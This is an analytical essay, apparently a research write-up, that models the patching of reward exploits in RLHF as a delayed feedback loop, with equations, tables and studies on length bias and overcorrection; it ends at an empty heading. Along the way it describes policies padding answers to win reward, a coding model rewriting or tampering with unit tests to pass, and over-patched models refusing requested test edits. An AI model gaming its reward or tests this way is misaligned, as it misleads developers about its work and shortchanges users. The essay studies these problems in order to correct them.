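# Correction gain and correction delay in patching reward exploits

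## Reward exploits and the repair loop

A reward exploit, often called reward hacking in the literature, is behaviour that earns a machine-learning model a high reward in training without doing what the reward's designers wanted. Developers tend to find an exploit some time after it appears, and they respond with a patch, which is a change to the reward, the data behind it or the training environment. In control theory, the mathematics engineers use to correct errors in systems such as thermostats and autopilots, a strong correction based on old readings can overshoot, while a weak one leaves more of the error in place. The same tradeoff may apply to reward patches, but this is a hypothesis. It could easily fail, because a thermostat controls one temperature and a patch to a language model's reward may change many behaviours at once.

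### From judgements to a trained policy

Nobody can write down a formula for a helpful answer, so developers usually rely on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They show people two answers to the same prompt, ask which is better, and collect many such comparisons. They then train a neural network, the reward model, to score each answer so that the gap between two scores predicts which answer people will pick. Under the standard Bradley–Terry model, a gap of 1 means people pick the higher-scoring answer about 73% of the time, and a gap of 2 about 88%. The judgements can also come from another AI model. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, survey both kinds of reward along with automatic checkers such as unit tests, and treat all of them as stand-ins that capture only part of what developers want.

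The policy is the model developers are training. It writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers add a KL penalty to keep the policy from moving too far from a reference model, which is usually the policy as it was before this stage of training. The full objective is the average score minus a weight, beta, times the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the reference model's.

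This objective has an exact solution, which Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, write for a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ as

$$\pi^{\star}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$$

The fully optimized policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by the exponential of the answer's score divided by beta, then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Because the score is in the exponent, even a small unearned bonus can greatly change the probabilities. Suppose two answers are equally good and equally likely under the reference model, but the reward model scores the longer one 0.05 higher. With beta at 0.02, a value Lamparth and colleagues used in their training runs, the fully optimized policy writes the longer answer about twelve times as often as the shorter one. Training usually stops short of the full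 optimum, but it moves the policy in that direction.

### Answers that are too long, then too short

*RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) traces unearned bonuses of this kind to a reward model that has to extrapolate from very limited feedback, and so assigns wrong scores to texts unlike its training data. Early in optimization this may do little harm, because high scores and good answers mostly go together. As optimization continues, the policy moves towards answers that the comparison data hardly covered, where superficial correlates of quality can dominate the score.

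Length is the most familiar of these correlates. People find complex answers hard to judge and often take length as a sign of thoroughness, so longer answers win more comparisons and the reward model learns to favor them. *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* (Bu, Huo and colleagues, 2025) describes the resulting bias as an erroneous assumption that people always prefer longer responses. The policy then pads its answers with repetition, formatting and empty phrases. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) measured the effect by grouping answers by length and separating the reward gained within groups from the reward gained by shifting toward longer answers. On two preference datasets, WebGPT and RLCD, shifts in length explained 70 to 90% of the gain. Some of the extra length may have been useful, so the figure doesn't show how much of it was waste.

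A patch can also overcorrect. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested reward models on grade-school maths problems, comparing a wrong answer with a right one that was either concise (averaging 171 words) or padded (averaging 477). An older reward model, based on DeBERTa, did no better than chance on the concise right answers but scored the padded ones above the wrong answers at a high rate. Several newer reward models erred in the other direction. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the bias toward verbosity, and the models penalized verbosity so much that a short wrong answer could outscore a long correct one.

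This is suggestive evidence that a patch went too far, but it is not a before-and-after test, because the older and newer models differ in architecture and training data as well as in whether anyone had tried to remove the length bias. The experiment also measures only scores, so it doesn't show whether a policy trained on those scores would become terse.

### Once round the loop

Suppose a good answer to a typical prompt runs to 300 words, and training on a length-biased reward has raised the average to 400. The exploitation level, meaning how far the behaviour stands above its intended level, is then 100 words. If the average fell to 250, the exploitation level would be minus 50. A single target length is a simplification, because the right length varies from prompt to prompt. Fein and colleagues ask instead that length alone make no difference to the score when correctness stays the same.

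The loop starts when the exploit appears during a round of training. A round is the optimization between two points at which developers could change the reward. While the flaw remains, each further round increases the exploitation by an amount called the *exploit pressure*, for example 20 words per round.

*Discovery delay* is the number of rounds between the exploit's appearance and developers noticing it. Lamparth and colleagues observe that such biases often surface only after training. This is unsurprising, because a successful exploit raises the reward, which looks like progress. At a pressure of 20 words a round, a discovery delay of five rounds adds another 100 words of padding before anyone starts to look for the cause.

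The developers must then diagnose the problem, which is easy to get wrong. Complaints about rambling answers may stem from the comparison data, the prompt template or a change in what users are asking. Once the developers have settled on a cause, they can subtract a penalty for each word, collect new comparisons that favour the concise answer, or edit the reward model directly. Fein and colleagues edit the reward model by finding a direction in its internal activations that separates verbose correct answers from concise ones, and removing it. Changing the reward doesn't by itself change a policy that already has the habit, so the developers must also retrain the policy. *Repair delay* is the number of rounds from discovery until the patch takes effect in the policy's behaviour. Correction delay is the sum of discovery delay and repair delay.

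*Correction gain* is the share of the observed exploitation that one round of patching removes. If developers observe 100 surplus words and the patch removes 50, the gain is 0.5. At a gain of 1 the patch removes exactly what they observed, and above 1 it removes more. Gain measures the change in the policy, so developers cannot determine it from the edit to the reward alone. Under the formula above, a penalty of 0.05 on the longer of two answers cuts its odds by a factor of about 12 when beta is 0.02, but by a factor of only about 1.6 when beta is 0.1.

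*Overcorrection* happens when a patch moves the behaviour past its intended level, or when it lowers the true reward (the thing developers actually value) by removing something useful. An average of 250 words would be overcorrection in the first sense. The second can happen while answers are still too long on average, if the patch removes worked steps and leaves the padding. Lamparth and colleagues use the term only for a mitigation that lowers true reward without changing any other spurious feature. If optimization shifts to another spurious feature and true reward fails to rise, they call it bias substitution. Their own length penalty was an example of bias substitution. It shortened the answers as intended, but the policy became overconfident and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell, which measuring length alone would not have shown.

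### Why one repair is not enough

A single patch would be enough if the patched reward captured everything developers care about. Lamparth and colleagues doubt that this is achievable and argue that repeated mitigation is unavoidable for learned rewards on tasks without an automatic check. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) make a more general argument in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, using a mathematical model in which a human sets an objective and a robot optimizes it.

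In their model, the world has $L$ attributes, and the human values more of each. Each attribute has a minimum value, and a resource limit prevents them from all increasing indefinitely together. The human can include only $J < L$ of the attributes in the proxy given to the robot. The robot changes the world step by step to increase the proxy and gives no weight to the omitted attributes.

Their example is a recommender system with four attributes: ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. No attribute can fall below zero. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement, which start at 1, while the other two start at 7. If the robot raises the first two equally and lowers the other two equally, staying at the resource limit, total utility rises from 16 to its maximum of 20, when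 all four attributes equal 5. The proxy is still rising at that point, so the robot continues until revenue and engagement reach about 7.1 and the other two reach zero. Total utility is then 14.1, lower than at the start.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that optimizing any fixed incomplete proxy indefinitely can drive utility below any given level. The proof needs a compactness condition, which says roughly that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either infeasible or bad. It also needs at least one omitted attribute to have a sufficiently low floor. The result depends heavily on this second requirement. With the floor at zero, utility in the recommender example falls about 1.9 points from its starting value and then stops falling. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* raises this objection and adds that compactness excludes every utility function with a worst possible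 value, although proxies can plainly fail in worlds where harm has a limit. Neth's more plausible replacement condition is that some omitted attribute matters so much that letting it fall to its floor would leave things worse than they are now, whatever else improved. Under that condition, fully optimizing the proxy leaves the human worse off. This weaker result is enough for the case of padded answers, where nobody expects infinite harm.

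Changing the proxy along the way can do better. In the interactive version of the model, the human observes the state of the world at regular intervals and either sends a new proxy or switches the robot off. This alone guarantees nothing, because a perverse robot could destroy a great deal of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in a mentioned one. The safest response to such a robot is to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the robot is efficient, meaning that it gives up omitted attributes only to gain on mentioned ones, and that the human always puts the $J$ most sensitive attributes in the proxy. An attribute's sensitivity is the extra utility from a little more of it, per unit of the resource limit that the increase uses up. Under these assumptions, any gain in the proxy close to the current state also increases true utility.

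The guarantee holds if the robot, moving at top speed, cannot leave that neighbourhood before the next update. Improvement can continue until the $J+1$ most sensitive attributes are equally sensitive. In the recommender example, revenue and engagement start out seven times as sensitive as the other two attributes, so they are the right proxy. Once all four attributes reach a value of 5, they are equally sensitive and the human should stop.

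None of this covers late updates. The interval sets how often the human acts, but at each update the human sees the current state and the new proxy takes effect at once. Suppose instead that the human reads an old report, from when revenue and engagement stood at 4, and correctly concludes that they deserved more then. They now stand at 6 and the other two have dropped to about 3.7, so updating the proxy from the old report pushes the system further the wrong way. A slower robot could probably tolerate a short lag, since the argument depends on staying near the point where the human measured the sensitivities, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell do not prove this.

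The result also does not allow for mistaken updates. The human in the model knows every sensitivity, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell leave uncertain preferences and limited human rationality to future work. Neth objects that someone who could measure every attribute and its effect on true utility would hardly need a proxy. Neth's fallback is to optimize until things get worse, stop, build a better proxy and start again. This requires knowing only the direction of change, but even that may be hard to learn in time, because the damage can appear late and a decline can have causes unrelated to the proxy. Developers who patch rewards face the same two obstacles in the form of discovery delay and faulty diagnosis.

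The model also has no setting for the strength of an update. The human swaps one proxy for another, whereas a developer has to decide how heavy a length penalty should be. Developers face the same choice in every cycle of iterated RLHF, when they retrain the reward model on judgements of the latest policy. In the earlier example, answers run 100 words too long. Ignoring any further pressure, suppose the developers patch at a gain of 0.8, but each patch takes two rounds to take effect. They measure 100 surplus words and order a cut of 80. One round later the surplus is still 100, because the first cut has not taken effect, so they order another 80. Once both cuts have taken effect, the answers are 60 words too short. At a gain of 0.4, the same two patches would have left them 20 words too long. The developers could have allowed for the first patch when ordering the second, if they remembered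 it and knew how much it would remove.

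## How delay limits the strength of a correction

One equation extends the two-patch example to any number of rounds. Write $x(t)$ for the exploitation level in round $t$, $r$ for the exploit pressure, $k$ for the correction gain and $d$ for the correction delay. Then

$$x(t+1) = x(t) + r - k\,x(t-d)$$

Exploitation in the next round equals exploitation in this round, plus what continued optimization adds, minus a share $k$ of what the developers observed $d$ rounds ago. Even the fastest patch takes effect only in the following round, so $d$ counts the rounds of delay beyond that. In the earlier example, each cut arrived two rounds after the measurement behind it, so $d = 1$. For the rounds after those two cuts, the equation predicts that at a gain of 0.8 the answers go from 60 to 76 words too short, and three rounds later are 55 words too long. At a gain of 0.4, they get at most 12 words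 too short, then return to the intended length with almost no further swing.

### Where exploitation settles

If exploitation stops changing, training must add as much as the developers remove, so $r = kx$ and the steady exploitation is $r/k$. With a pressure of 20 words per round and a gain of 0.4, answers stay 50 words too long for as long as the pressure lasts. The developers remove only 40% of the surplus they see, so they must see 50 surplus words before their cut matches the 20 words that training adds. A higher gain lowers the steady exploitation. Delay does not appear in $r/k$ and matters only because it restricts which gains are usable.

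The equation so far assumes that padding persists in the policy from one round to the next. It also applies if padding instead depends on how strongly the reward currently favours length, and the developers keep each patch in the reward when they add the next. Let $p(t)$ be the exploitation that the unpatched reward would produce and $u(t)$ the amount that all the patches so far remove, so that $x(t) = p(t) - u(t)$. In each round the developers add $k\,x(t-d)$ to $u$. If $p$ rises by $r$ per round, subtracting the change in $u$ from the change in $p$ gives the same equation as before. The same limits therefore apply to patches that accumulate while the pull toward length rises steadily.

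Control engineers call a correction that adds up past errors integral action. The Stanford lecture *Integral action* gives zero steady-state tracking error as the method's main attraction, and notes that some systems integrate on their own, such as a motor whose shaft keeps the angle that earlier voltages gave it. A policy that keeps its padding habit from round to round is such a system. Its steady-state error can be zero only if the pull toward length is constant ($r = 0$). If the pull keeps rising, the patches stay $r/k$ behind it.

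Patches that do not accumulate do worse. Suppose the developers set the length penalty afresh each round, in proportion to the latest reading, and discard the old one. With a constant pull $p$ and a penalty strength $K$, exploitation follows

$$x(t+1) = p - K\,x(t-d)$$

and settles at $p/(1+K)$. If the unpatched reward would produce 100 surplus words, then $K = 0.5$ leaves 67 of them permanently. The penalty exists only while the surplus exists, so it can never remove the whole surplus. Nor can the developers simply raise $K$, because in this equation the swings stop dying out once $K$ reaches 1, at any delay, and the offset at that point is still half the original. A policy that responds to a new penalty gradually would allow a larger $K$, though some offset would remain. If the pull rises, the offset rises with it and has no upper limit.

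So there is a good reason to let patches accumulate. But accumulation also makes delay dangerous, because each round based on an old reading adds another cut to those that have yet to take effect.

### Two limits on the gain

Pressure shifts the level around which exploitation moves, from zero to $r/k$, but has no effect on whether departures from that level grow or shrink. To study the departures it is enough to drop $r$ and look for solutions that multiply by the same number $\lambda$ in every round. Putting $x(t) = \lambda^t$ into the equation gives

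$$k = \lambda^d(1-\lambda)$$

A positive $\lambda$ below 1 produces a smooth decline. A negative or complex $\lambda$ produces swings that die out if $|\lambda|$ is below 1 and grow if it is above 1.

The limit for avoiding oscillation follows from a little calculus. Between 0 and 1, the right-hand side is largest at $\lambda = d/(d+1)$, where it equals

$$\frac{d^d}{(d+1)^{d+1}}$$

If the gain exceeds this limit, no positive $\lambda$ solves the equation, and every departure from zero eventually swings from one side of zero to the other. Benekas, Kashkynbayev and Stavroulakis (2020), in *A sharp oscillation criterion for a difference equation with constant delay*, state that this limit is exact for a constant gain. At or below it, a sudden jump in exploitation declines to zero without crossing it.

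For stability, the borderline case is a swing that neither grows nor shrinks. Then $\lambda$ has size 1 and can be written $e^{i\omega}$, where $\omega$ is the angle the swing advances in one round. The size of $1-\lambda$ is $2\sin(\omega/2)$, and this has to equal $k$. The angles on the two sides of the equation also have to match, and they first do so at $\omega = \pi/(2d+1)$. The loop is therefore stable when

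$$0 < k < 2\sin\left(\frac{\pi}{4d+2}\right)$$

The result goes back to Levin and May (1976), in *A note on difference-delay equations*, and to later work by Kuruklis. Matsunaga (1999), in *The asymptotic stability of $x_{n+1}-x_{n}+Ax_{n-k}=0$*, credits both, writes the limit in the equivalent form $2\cos(d\pi/(2d+1))$, and proves it as a special case of a theorem about two quantities. One step of the proof shows that values of $\lambda$ of size 1 can only grow in size as the gain increases, so raising the gain further cannot stabilize a loop that too much gain has made unstable.

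At the stability limit, a full cycle takes $4d+2$ rounds, or ten rounds when $d = 2$. The developers order their largest cut when exploitation peaks, but the cut takes effect about a quarter of a cycle later. By then exploitation is already falling past its steady level, and the cut pushes it further below.

| Delay $d$ | Stable if $k$ is below | No oscillation if $k$ is at most | Lowest steady exploitation without oscillation |
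|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | $r$ |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | $4r$ |
| 2 | 0.618 | 0.148 | $6.75r$ |
| 4 | 0.347 | 0.082 | $12.2r$ |

The last column gives $r/k$ at the highest gain that avoids oscillation. At a pressure of 20 words per round, developers who want to avoid oscillation must accept at least 20 surplus words when $d = 0$, 80 when $d = 1$, 135 when $d = 2$ and 244 when $d = 4$. A surplus of 244 words would turn an answer that should be 300 words long into one of 544.

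When rounds are short compared with the delay, a continuous version is easier to remember:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = r - k\,x(t-\tau)$$

Here $k$ is a rate, the share removed per unit of time, and $\tau$ is the delay in the same units. The loop is stable if $k\tau$ is below $\pi/2$ and does not oscillate if $k\tau$ is at most $1/e$, about 0.37. Without oscillation, steady exploitation is therefore at least $e \cdot r \cdot \tau$. The stability limit follows from a theorem by Hayes. *Optimal linear stability condition for scalar differential equations with distributed delay* (Bernard and Crauste, 2014) restates the theorem for a more general equation. Benekas and colleagues present the limit of $1/e$ alongside its discrete counterpart and explain how the discrete limit approaches it as $d$ grows.

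The continuous formulas closely match the table if $\tau$ is set to $d + 1/2$. With $d = 4$, for example, they give a floor of $e \times 4.5 \approx 12.2$ times the pressure. Each further round of delay raises the floor by about 2.7 times the pressure. For long delays, the stability limit is about 4.3 times the limit for avoiding oscillation, so there is a wide range of gains at which exploitation oscillates but eventually settles.

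### Swinging without going too far

Whether a gain in that range does harm depends on where the exploitation came from. The following table shows four cases with $d = 2$ and no exploitation before round 0. In the two pressure cases, exploitation starts at zero and training adds 1 every round. In the two jump cases, exploitation jumps to 10 in round 0 and training adds nothing more.

| Round | Pressure, $k = 0.4$ | Pressure, $k = 0.7$ | Jump, $k = 0.4$ | Jump, $k = 0.14$ |
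|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 6.0 | 8.6 |
| 5 | 3.8 | 2.9 | −2.0 | 5.8 |
| 7 | 3.2 | 0.5 | −5.2 | 3.6 |
| 9 | 2.2 | −0.8 | −2.6 | 2.1 |
| 11 | 1.9 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 14 | 2.5 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| 18 | 2.7 | −1.6 | −1.1 | 0.2 |

Under continuing pressure, a gain of 0.4 is well above the no-oscillation limit of 0.148, and exploitation oscillates. It climbs to 3.8, falls to 1.9, rises to 2.8 and settles at 2.5. It stays above the intended level throughout, but developers who saw the surplus halve between rounds 5 and 11 and then start to grow again might well think they had overcorrected.

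A gain of 0.7 is above the stability limit of 0.618. Exploitation falls below zero by round 8, and the swings grow, with peaks of 3.3, 4.0 and 5.2. At a gain of 0.6, the first trough only just reaches zero, so from this starting point overcorrection appears only when the loop is nearly unstable. This is because the pressure itself keeps the behaviour above its intended level.

After a jump there is no such pressure, and the same gain of 0.4 takes exploitation from 10 to −5.2. The overshoot comes from the patches ordered in rounds 0, 1 and 2, when every reading was still 10. Together they remove 12, and the readings of 6 and 2 then lead to further cuts. At a gain of 0.14, just under the no-oscillation limit, exploitation declines smoothly and never crosses zero.

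Oscillation, which is movement back and forth around the steady level, is therefore different from overcorrection, which here means movement past the intended level of zero. The steady level is zero only when the pressure is zero.

Because corrections take effect late, developers who remove the root cause of an exploit can overcorrect, even with a gain that was safe while the flaw remained. Suppose exploitation has settled at 2.5 under a pressure of 1 and a gain of 0.4, and the developers then eliminate the pressure. The cuts already on their way were sized to offset that pressure, so they carry exploitation down to −1.3 within five rounds.

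Overcorrection can also occur without oscillation. If the right length is 300 words and the developers aim for 250, even a gentle patch with no delay will bring the answers smoothly to a length that is 50 words too short. Fein and colleagues found newer reward models that penalize long correct answers, and a badly chosen target could explain this. A patch that went too far is therefore not evidence of delayed feedback unless other data, such as repeated measurements over time, distinguish a late correction from a badly aimed one.

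### What a gentle patch costs

A lower gain leaves a higher steady level of exploitation for as long as the pressure continues. At $d = 2$, that level is $7.1r$ with a gain of 0.14 and $2.5r$ with a gain of 0.4.

After a single jump of size $J$, exploitation goes to zero at any stable gain, so what matters is how much accumulates along the way. Adding up the equation over all rounds gives the answer. The left-hand changes sum to $-J$, because exploitation falls from $J$ to zero, and the corrections sum to $k$ times the total of $x$. Hence

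$$\sum_t x(t) = \frac{J}{k}$$

For a jump of 10, the cumulative exploitation is 71 at a gain of 0.14 and 25 at a gain of 0.4, so by this measure the stronger patch looks almost three times as good.

Much of that advantage comes from subtracting the deficit from the surplus. At a gain of 0.4, the 25 is a surplus of about 50 minus a deficit of about 25, but a padded answer to one user does not make up for a too-short answer to another. If surplus and deficit both count as harm, the total at a gain of 0.4 is 75, slightly worse than the 71 at a gain of 0.14. Exploitation also settles sooner at the lower gain, staying within 1 of its intended level from round 12 onward rather than from round 20.

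More generally, for $d \geq 1$, departures die out fastest in the long run at the no-oscillation limit, where each round eventually shrinks them to about $d/(d+1)$ of their previous size. A lower gain makes the smooth decline slower, and a higher one produces swings that take longer to fade. A gentle correction is therefore a large disadvantage when an exploit is under constant pressure, but only a small one when the exploit is a one-off. Developers may not know which kind they have when they first discover an exploit.

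The same cancellation explains why delay can have little effect on a long-run average even when there are large swings along the way. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) analyses a controller for overseeing AI systems that updates on observed losses. If every loss arrives at most $D$ rounds late, the delay adds only a term of order $D/(t+1)$ to the controller's guarantee on a running average, and this term vanishes with time. In the patching equation, too, the average exploitation over the $T$ rounds after a jump shrinks roughly as $J/(kT)$ at any stable gain, an expression that does not include the delay.

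How much gain is best depends on whether too much or too little of the behaviour does more harm. For the jump of 10 with $d = 2$, adding up the surplus and the deficit separately gives:

| Gain $k$ | Total surplus | Total deficit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 71.4 | 0 |
| 0.18 | 56.3 | 0.7 |
| 0.24 | 47.2 | 5.5 |
| 0.30 | 44.8 | 11.4 |
| 0.40 | 49.8 | 24.8 |

In every row, 30 units of the surplus come from the three rounds before any patch can take effect, so no choice of gain can reduce them. If a unit of deficit is as harmful as a unit of surplus, a gain of about 0.24 minimises total harm. If deficits are five times as harmful, the best gain falls to about 0.18. This might be true of a maths tutor, where a padded solution wastes a minute but a missing step leaves the student stuck. If surpluses are five times as harmful, the best gain rises only to about 0.28.

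The range of best gains is limited because the surplus starts to rise again, along with the deficit, above a gain of about 0.3. Exploitation rebounds after the deficit and adds new surplus. Even developers who do not care about overcorrection would have no reason to use a gain of 0.4 here. All three best gains are above the no-oscillation limit and less than half the stability limit, so a small swing is worth accepting in this example.

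These figures are based on the assumption that harm is proportional to the size of the error, which is often false. If small deficits are harmless and large ones serious, somewhat higher gains would look better than they do in the table. The figures also apply only to a jump. Under a constant pressure of 1 starting from zero, no deficit occurs until the gain reaches about 0.6, so the relative harm of deficits hardly affects the choice of gain. A team that faces steady pressure with occasional jumps has to compromise between the gains that suit each.

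### When the delay and the gain vary

The equation assumes that every patch is based on measurements of the same age. But some exploits are found within one round and others only after many, and the effect of this variation depends on its form.

The delay can be a blend, in which each correction draws on readings of different ages, as when some user complaints arrive quickly and others slowly. Bernard and Crauste prove for the continuous equation, under a mild condition on very long delays, that if the loop is stable with a single fixed delay, it is also stable with any blend that has the same mean. They credit Krisztin with the proof for the case relevant here, in which the whole correction is delayed. A developer who knows only the average age of the information behind a patch can therefore use the fixed-delay stability limit as a cautious choice. However, spreading the delays more widely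 does not always make the loop more stable, and Bernard and Crauste acknowledge counterexamples.

A correction may also rely on a single reading whose age changes over time, perhaps because one investigation takes a week and the next a month. *On exponential stability of linear and nonlinear delay differential equations* (Berezansky, Braverman and Domoshnitsky, 2026) reviews the known conditions. When the gain and the delay may both vary, the guarantee of stability requires the gain added up over the delay to stay below 3/2, compared with $\pi/2$, or about 1.57, when both are constant. The limit is lower still when several corrections run at once, such as a quick change to a length penalty alongside a slow collection of new comparisons. If their gains and delays all vary, the guarantee requires the sum of each correction's gain times its longest delay to be less than 1.

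Developers who stay below the no-oscillation limit have more room for error. *New Stability Conditions for Linear Difference Equations using Bohl-Perron Type Theorems* (2009) proves that exploitation dies away after a jump even when both the delay and the gain vary, provided that the developers keep correcting and the gain never exceeds the no-oscillation limit for the longest delay. A team whose delay ranges from one to four rounds could therefore safely use a gain of 0.08 throughout. However, steady exploitation would be about $12r$, even in periods when the delay is short and a gain of 0.25 would not have caused oscillation.

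However, an average gain below the limit is not enough to prevent oscillation. Benekas and colleagues construct an example with a delay of two rounds, in which the gain drifts slowly up and down between 0.111 and a peak above 0.148. The gain can stay below the limit for long stretches, yet every solution oscillates. Because the drift keeps slowing down, the gain eventually stays above the limit long enough each time to produce a swing.

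### One behaviour and a proportional response

Nothing in the equation pulls exploitation back without delay. A KL penalty may do so, since it acts on the policy during optimization and doesn't wait for anyone to notice a problem. If it removes a share $a$ of the exploitation per unit of time, the continuous equation becomes

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = r - a\,x(t) - k\,x(t-\tau)$$

This loop is stable at any delay if $a$ is at least $k$, by a theorem of Hayes that Bernard and Crauste restate. If $a$ is half of $k$, the longest safe delay rises from $1.57/k$ to $2.42/k$. Steady exploitation also falls, to $r/(a+k)$. The equation leaves out two drawbacks of the penalty, which are that it also holds back useful changes and that the reference model's answers may themselves be the wrong length.

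The equation also has only one behaviour in it. Matsunaga analyses a correction that acts on two quantities at once. Suppose that cutting surplus length also makes the answers less confident, while cutting surplus confidence makes them longer. Matsunaga represents such cross-effects as a rotation of the correction by an angle $\theta$, and the stability limit becomes

$$2\cos\left(\frac{d\pi + |\theta|}{2d+1}\right)$$

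With $d = 2$, a rotation of 30 degrees lowers the limit from 0.618 to 0.416. At 90 degrees no positive gain is stable, because each correction acts entirely on the wrong behaviour. If the side effects run in only one direction, with length patches changing confidence but not the reverse, each behaviour keeps its original limit. These results assume that the developers measure both behaviours, so the equation does not cover a patch that moves exploitation to a feature nobody measures.

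The limits also assume that the response is proportional, so that twice the surplus leads to twice the cut. The exponential in the formula for the optimized policy makes this doubtful for large patches. If a penalty cuts the odds of a long answer twelvefold, doubling it cuts them 144-fold, but the average length cannot fall in the same proportion because most of the long answers are already gone. Linear equations are usually justified as approximations of the true response near the steady level, and Berezansky and colleagues derive theirs from nonlinear models in this way. The limits are therefore more trustworthy for small departures from that level than for large ones.

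For the same reason, the swings at a gain of 0.7 would not grow forever. An answer cannot have fewer than zero words, and a policy cannot pad every answer without limit, so answers would more likely keep alternating between too long and too short. For some exploits, such as a coding model tampering with unit tests, the intended level is zero. In those cases $x$ cannot go negative, so overcorrection would have to take another form that the equation has no variable for, such as refusing to edit test files even when the user asks for it.

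### Allowing for patches already on the way

The assumption that matters most may be that the developers ignore their pending patches, as in the two-patch example. This reasonably fits separate teams that each respond to the same outdated report, but a careful team would subtract the pending cuts before ordering another.

If the developers do this and know exactly how much each pending patch will remove, they can use a gain of 1 without oscillation. After a jump, the first cut to arrive removes the whole surplus and no further cuts follow. Under continuing pressure, steady exploitation is $(d+1)r$, the amount training adds between a reading and the effect of its patch. With $d = 2$ this is $3r$, less than half the floor of $6.75r$ in the table. If the developers could also predict the pressure, they could cancel it in advance and bring steady exploitation to zero.

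The floors in the table thus come from a simple rule, not from delay itself. Delay makes developers act on old readings, but they need to make weaker corrections only to the extent that they cannot predict the pending effects of their earlier patches. An engineer can measure how a room responds to a thermostat in an afternoon. Developers patching a reward have to estimate how far a retrained policy will move in response to an edit whose effect they have not yet seen, and their estimate may be badly wrong.

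## Noisy reports and uncertain repairs

In the patching equation, developers know exactly how long the answers are, and each patch removes exactly the share they intend. Real developers can misjudge both the length and the effect of a patch, so a strong patch can do harm even with no delay and a gain well below the stability limit. Statisticians and economists worked out how much caution such errors justify long before reward models existed.

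### Correcting chance

The statistician W. Edwards Deming illustrated the problem with an experiment, described by the Deming Institute, in which someone drops marbles through a funnel onto a sheet of paper and tries to make them stop as close as possible to a target. The marbles scatter even when the funnel is perfectly aimed. A natural response to a miss is to move the funnel the same distance in the opposite direction, a rule that Quality Digest quotes from Deming's *Out of the Crisis*.

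To see what this rule costs, let $m$ be the funnel's distance from the target and $\varepsilon$ the random scatter, with variance $\sigma^2$. The marble lands at $m + \varepsilon$, and the person moves the funnel by a share $k$ of the miss:

$$m(t+1) = m(t) - k\,[m(t) + \varepsilon(t)] = (1-k)\,m(t) - k\,\varepsilon(t)$$

Once the funnel's variance $v$ has settled, it must satisfy $v = (1-k)^2 v + k^2\sigma^2$, so $v = k\sigma^2/(2-k)$. The scatter of the next marble comes on top of this, and the variance of the landing point is

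$$\sigma^2 + \frac{k\sigma^2}{2-k} = \frac{2\sigma^2}{2-k}$$

The variance is $2\sigma^2$ at $k = 1$, twice what it would be if nobody moved the funnel, and $1.11\sigma^2$ at $k = 0.2$.

This is the patching equation with no delay and no pressure, but with an error in each reading. Measurement error does not harm users directly, so the relevant variance is that of $m$, the true exploitation level. Suppose the answers are already the right length on average, but the developers' measurements have a standard deviation of 50 words. If they correct every reading in full, the patches alone give the true average a standard deviation of 50 words. With a gain of 0.2, the standard deviation is 17 words.

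Delay makes this worse. With $d = 1$, the same method gives a variance of

$$\frac{k(1+k)}{(1-k)(2+k)}\,\sigma^2$$

The extra round of delay raises the standard deviation only from 17 to 18 words at a gain of 0.2, but from 41 to 80 words at a gain of 0.8, even though the loop is still stable.

Reshef's *Tampering with a System vs. System Improvement* shows that two other ways of moving the funnel do even more damage. If each correction starts from the original target instead of the funnel's last position, the system "explodes". Developers do the equivalent when they set the length penalty from scratch each round at $K = 1$. At that strength, swings don't die out, and new errors make them grow without limit. If each move puts the funnel directly over the spot where the last marble landed, the marbles wander further and further from the target. A team risks the same drift if it uses the latest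 model's answers as the standard for the next model, because the standard then includes every past error.

Leaving the funnel alone is best only if it is correctly aimed and stays that way. In *A Different View of the Funnel Experiment*, Macgregor (1990) replies to Deming that this is uncommon in continuous process industries, where active control has worked well for decades. Reward patching may be closer to those industries, since continued optimization keeps changing the policy.

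The derivation above extends easily to this case. If the true level also takes a random step of variance $q$ each round, its variance becomes $(k^2\sigma^2 + q)/(2k - k^2)$, which is smallest when

$$\frac{k^2}{1-k} = \frac{q}{\sigma^2}$$

With a reading error of 50 words, the best gain is 0.2 if the true average typically moves by 11 words a round, and 0.5 if it moves by 35. The best gain is also higher under steady pressure. At a pressure of 20 words per round, with the same reading error and no random steps, a gain of about 0.66 gives the smallest average squared surplus. A gain this high is usable only when the delay is short, since it is already unstable at $d = 2$.

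### One striking report

Reshef defines tampering as making harmful changes in reaction to chance events. Developers who patch a reward because of one alarming report may be tampering, especially if they noticed the report because it was alarming. Suppose a team measures surplus answer length on twenty kinds of prompt, each with an error of 30 words, and the policy has no real surplus on any of them. The largest of the twenty readings will still average about 56 words. If the team corrects for that reading in full, it will make good answers about 56 words too short.

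The remedy in *Deming's Funnel Problem* is to drop several marbles without touching the funnel, find their average position and adjust once. This takes time with marbles, but a policy can write thousands of answers in a single round, so developers can average out chance differences between answers with little delay. More answers do not help with errors that all the answers share, such as when an AI judge mistakes every numbered list for padding.

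Even a large sample may leave the rate of a rare exploit very uncertain. If one of 1,000 randomly chosen transcripts shows test tampering, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 0.0025% to 0.56%, a more than 200-fold range. A penalty that suits one end of this range could be far too heavy or too light at the other.

A single report can still justify a repair. If a coding model passes its tests by rewriting them, one transcript proves that the environment allows this, and developers can make the test files read-only without knowing how often it happens. The funnel argument applies when developers must choose the size of a correction from a noisy estimate of the problem, so it doesn't justify leaving a known exploit unpatched.

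### Corrections that arrive out of step

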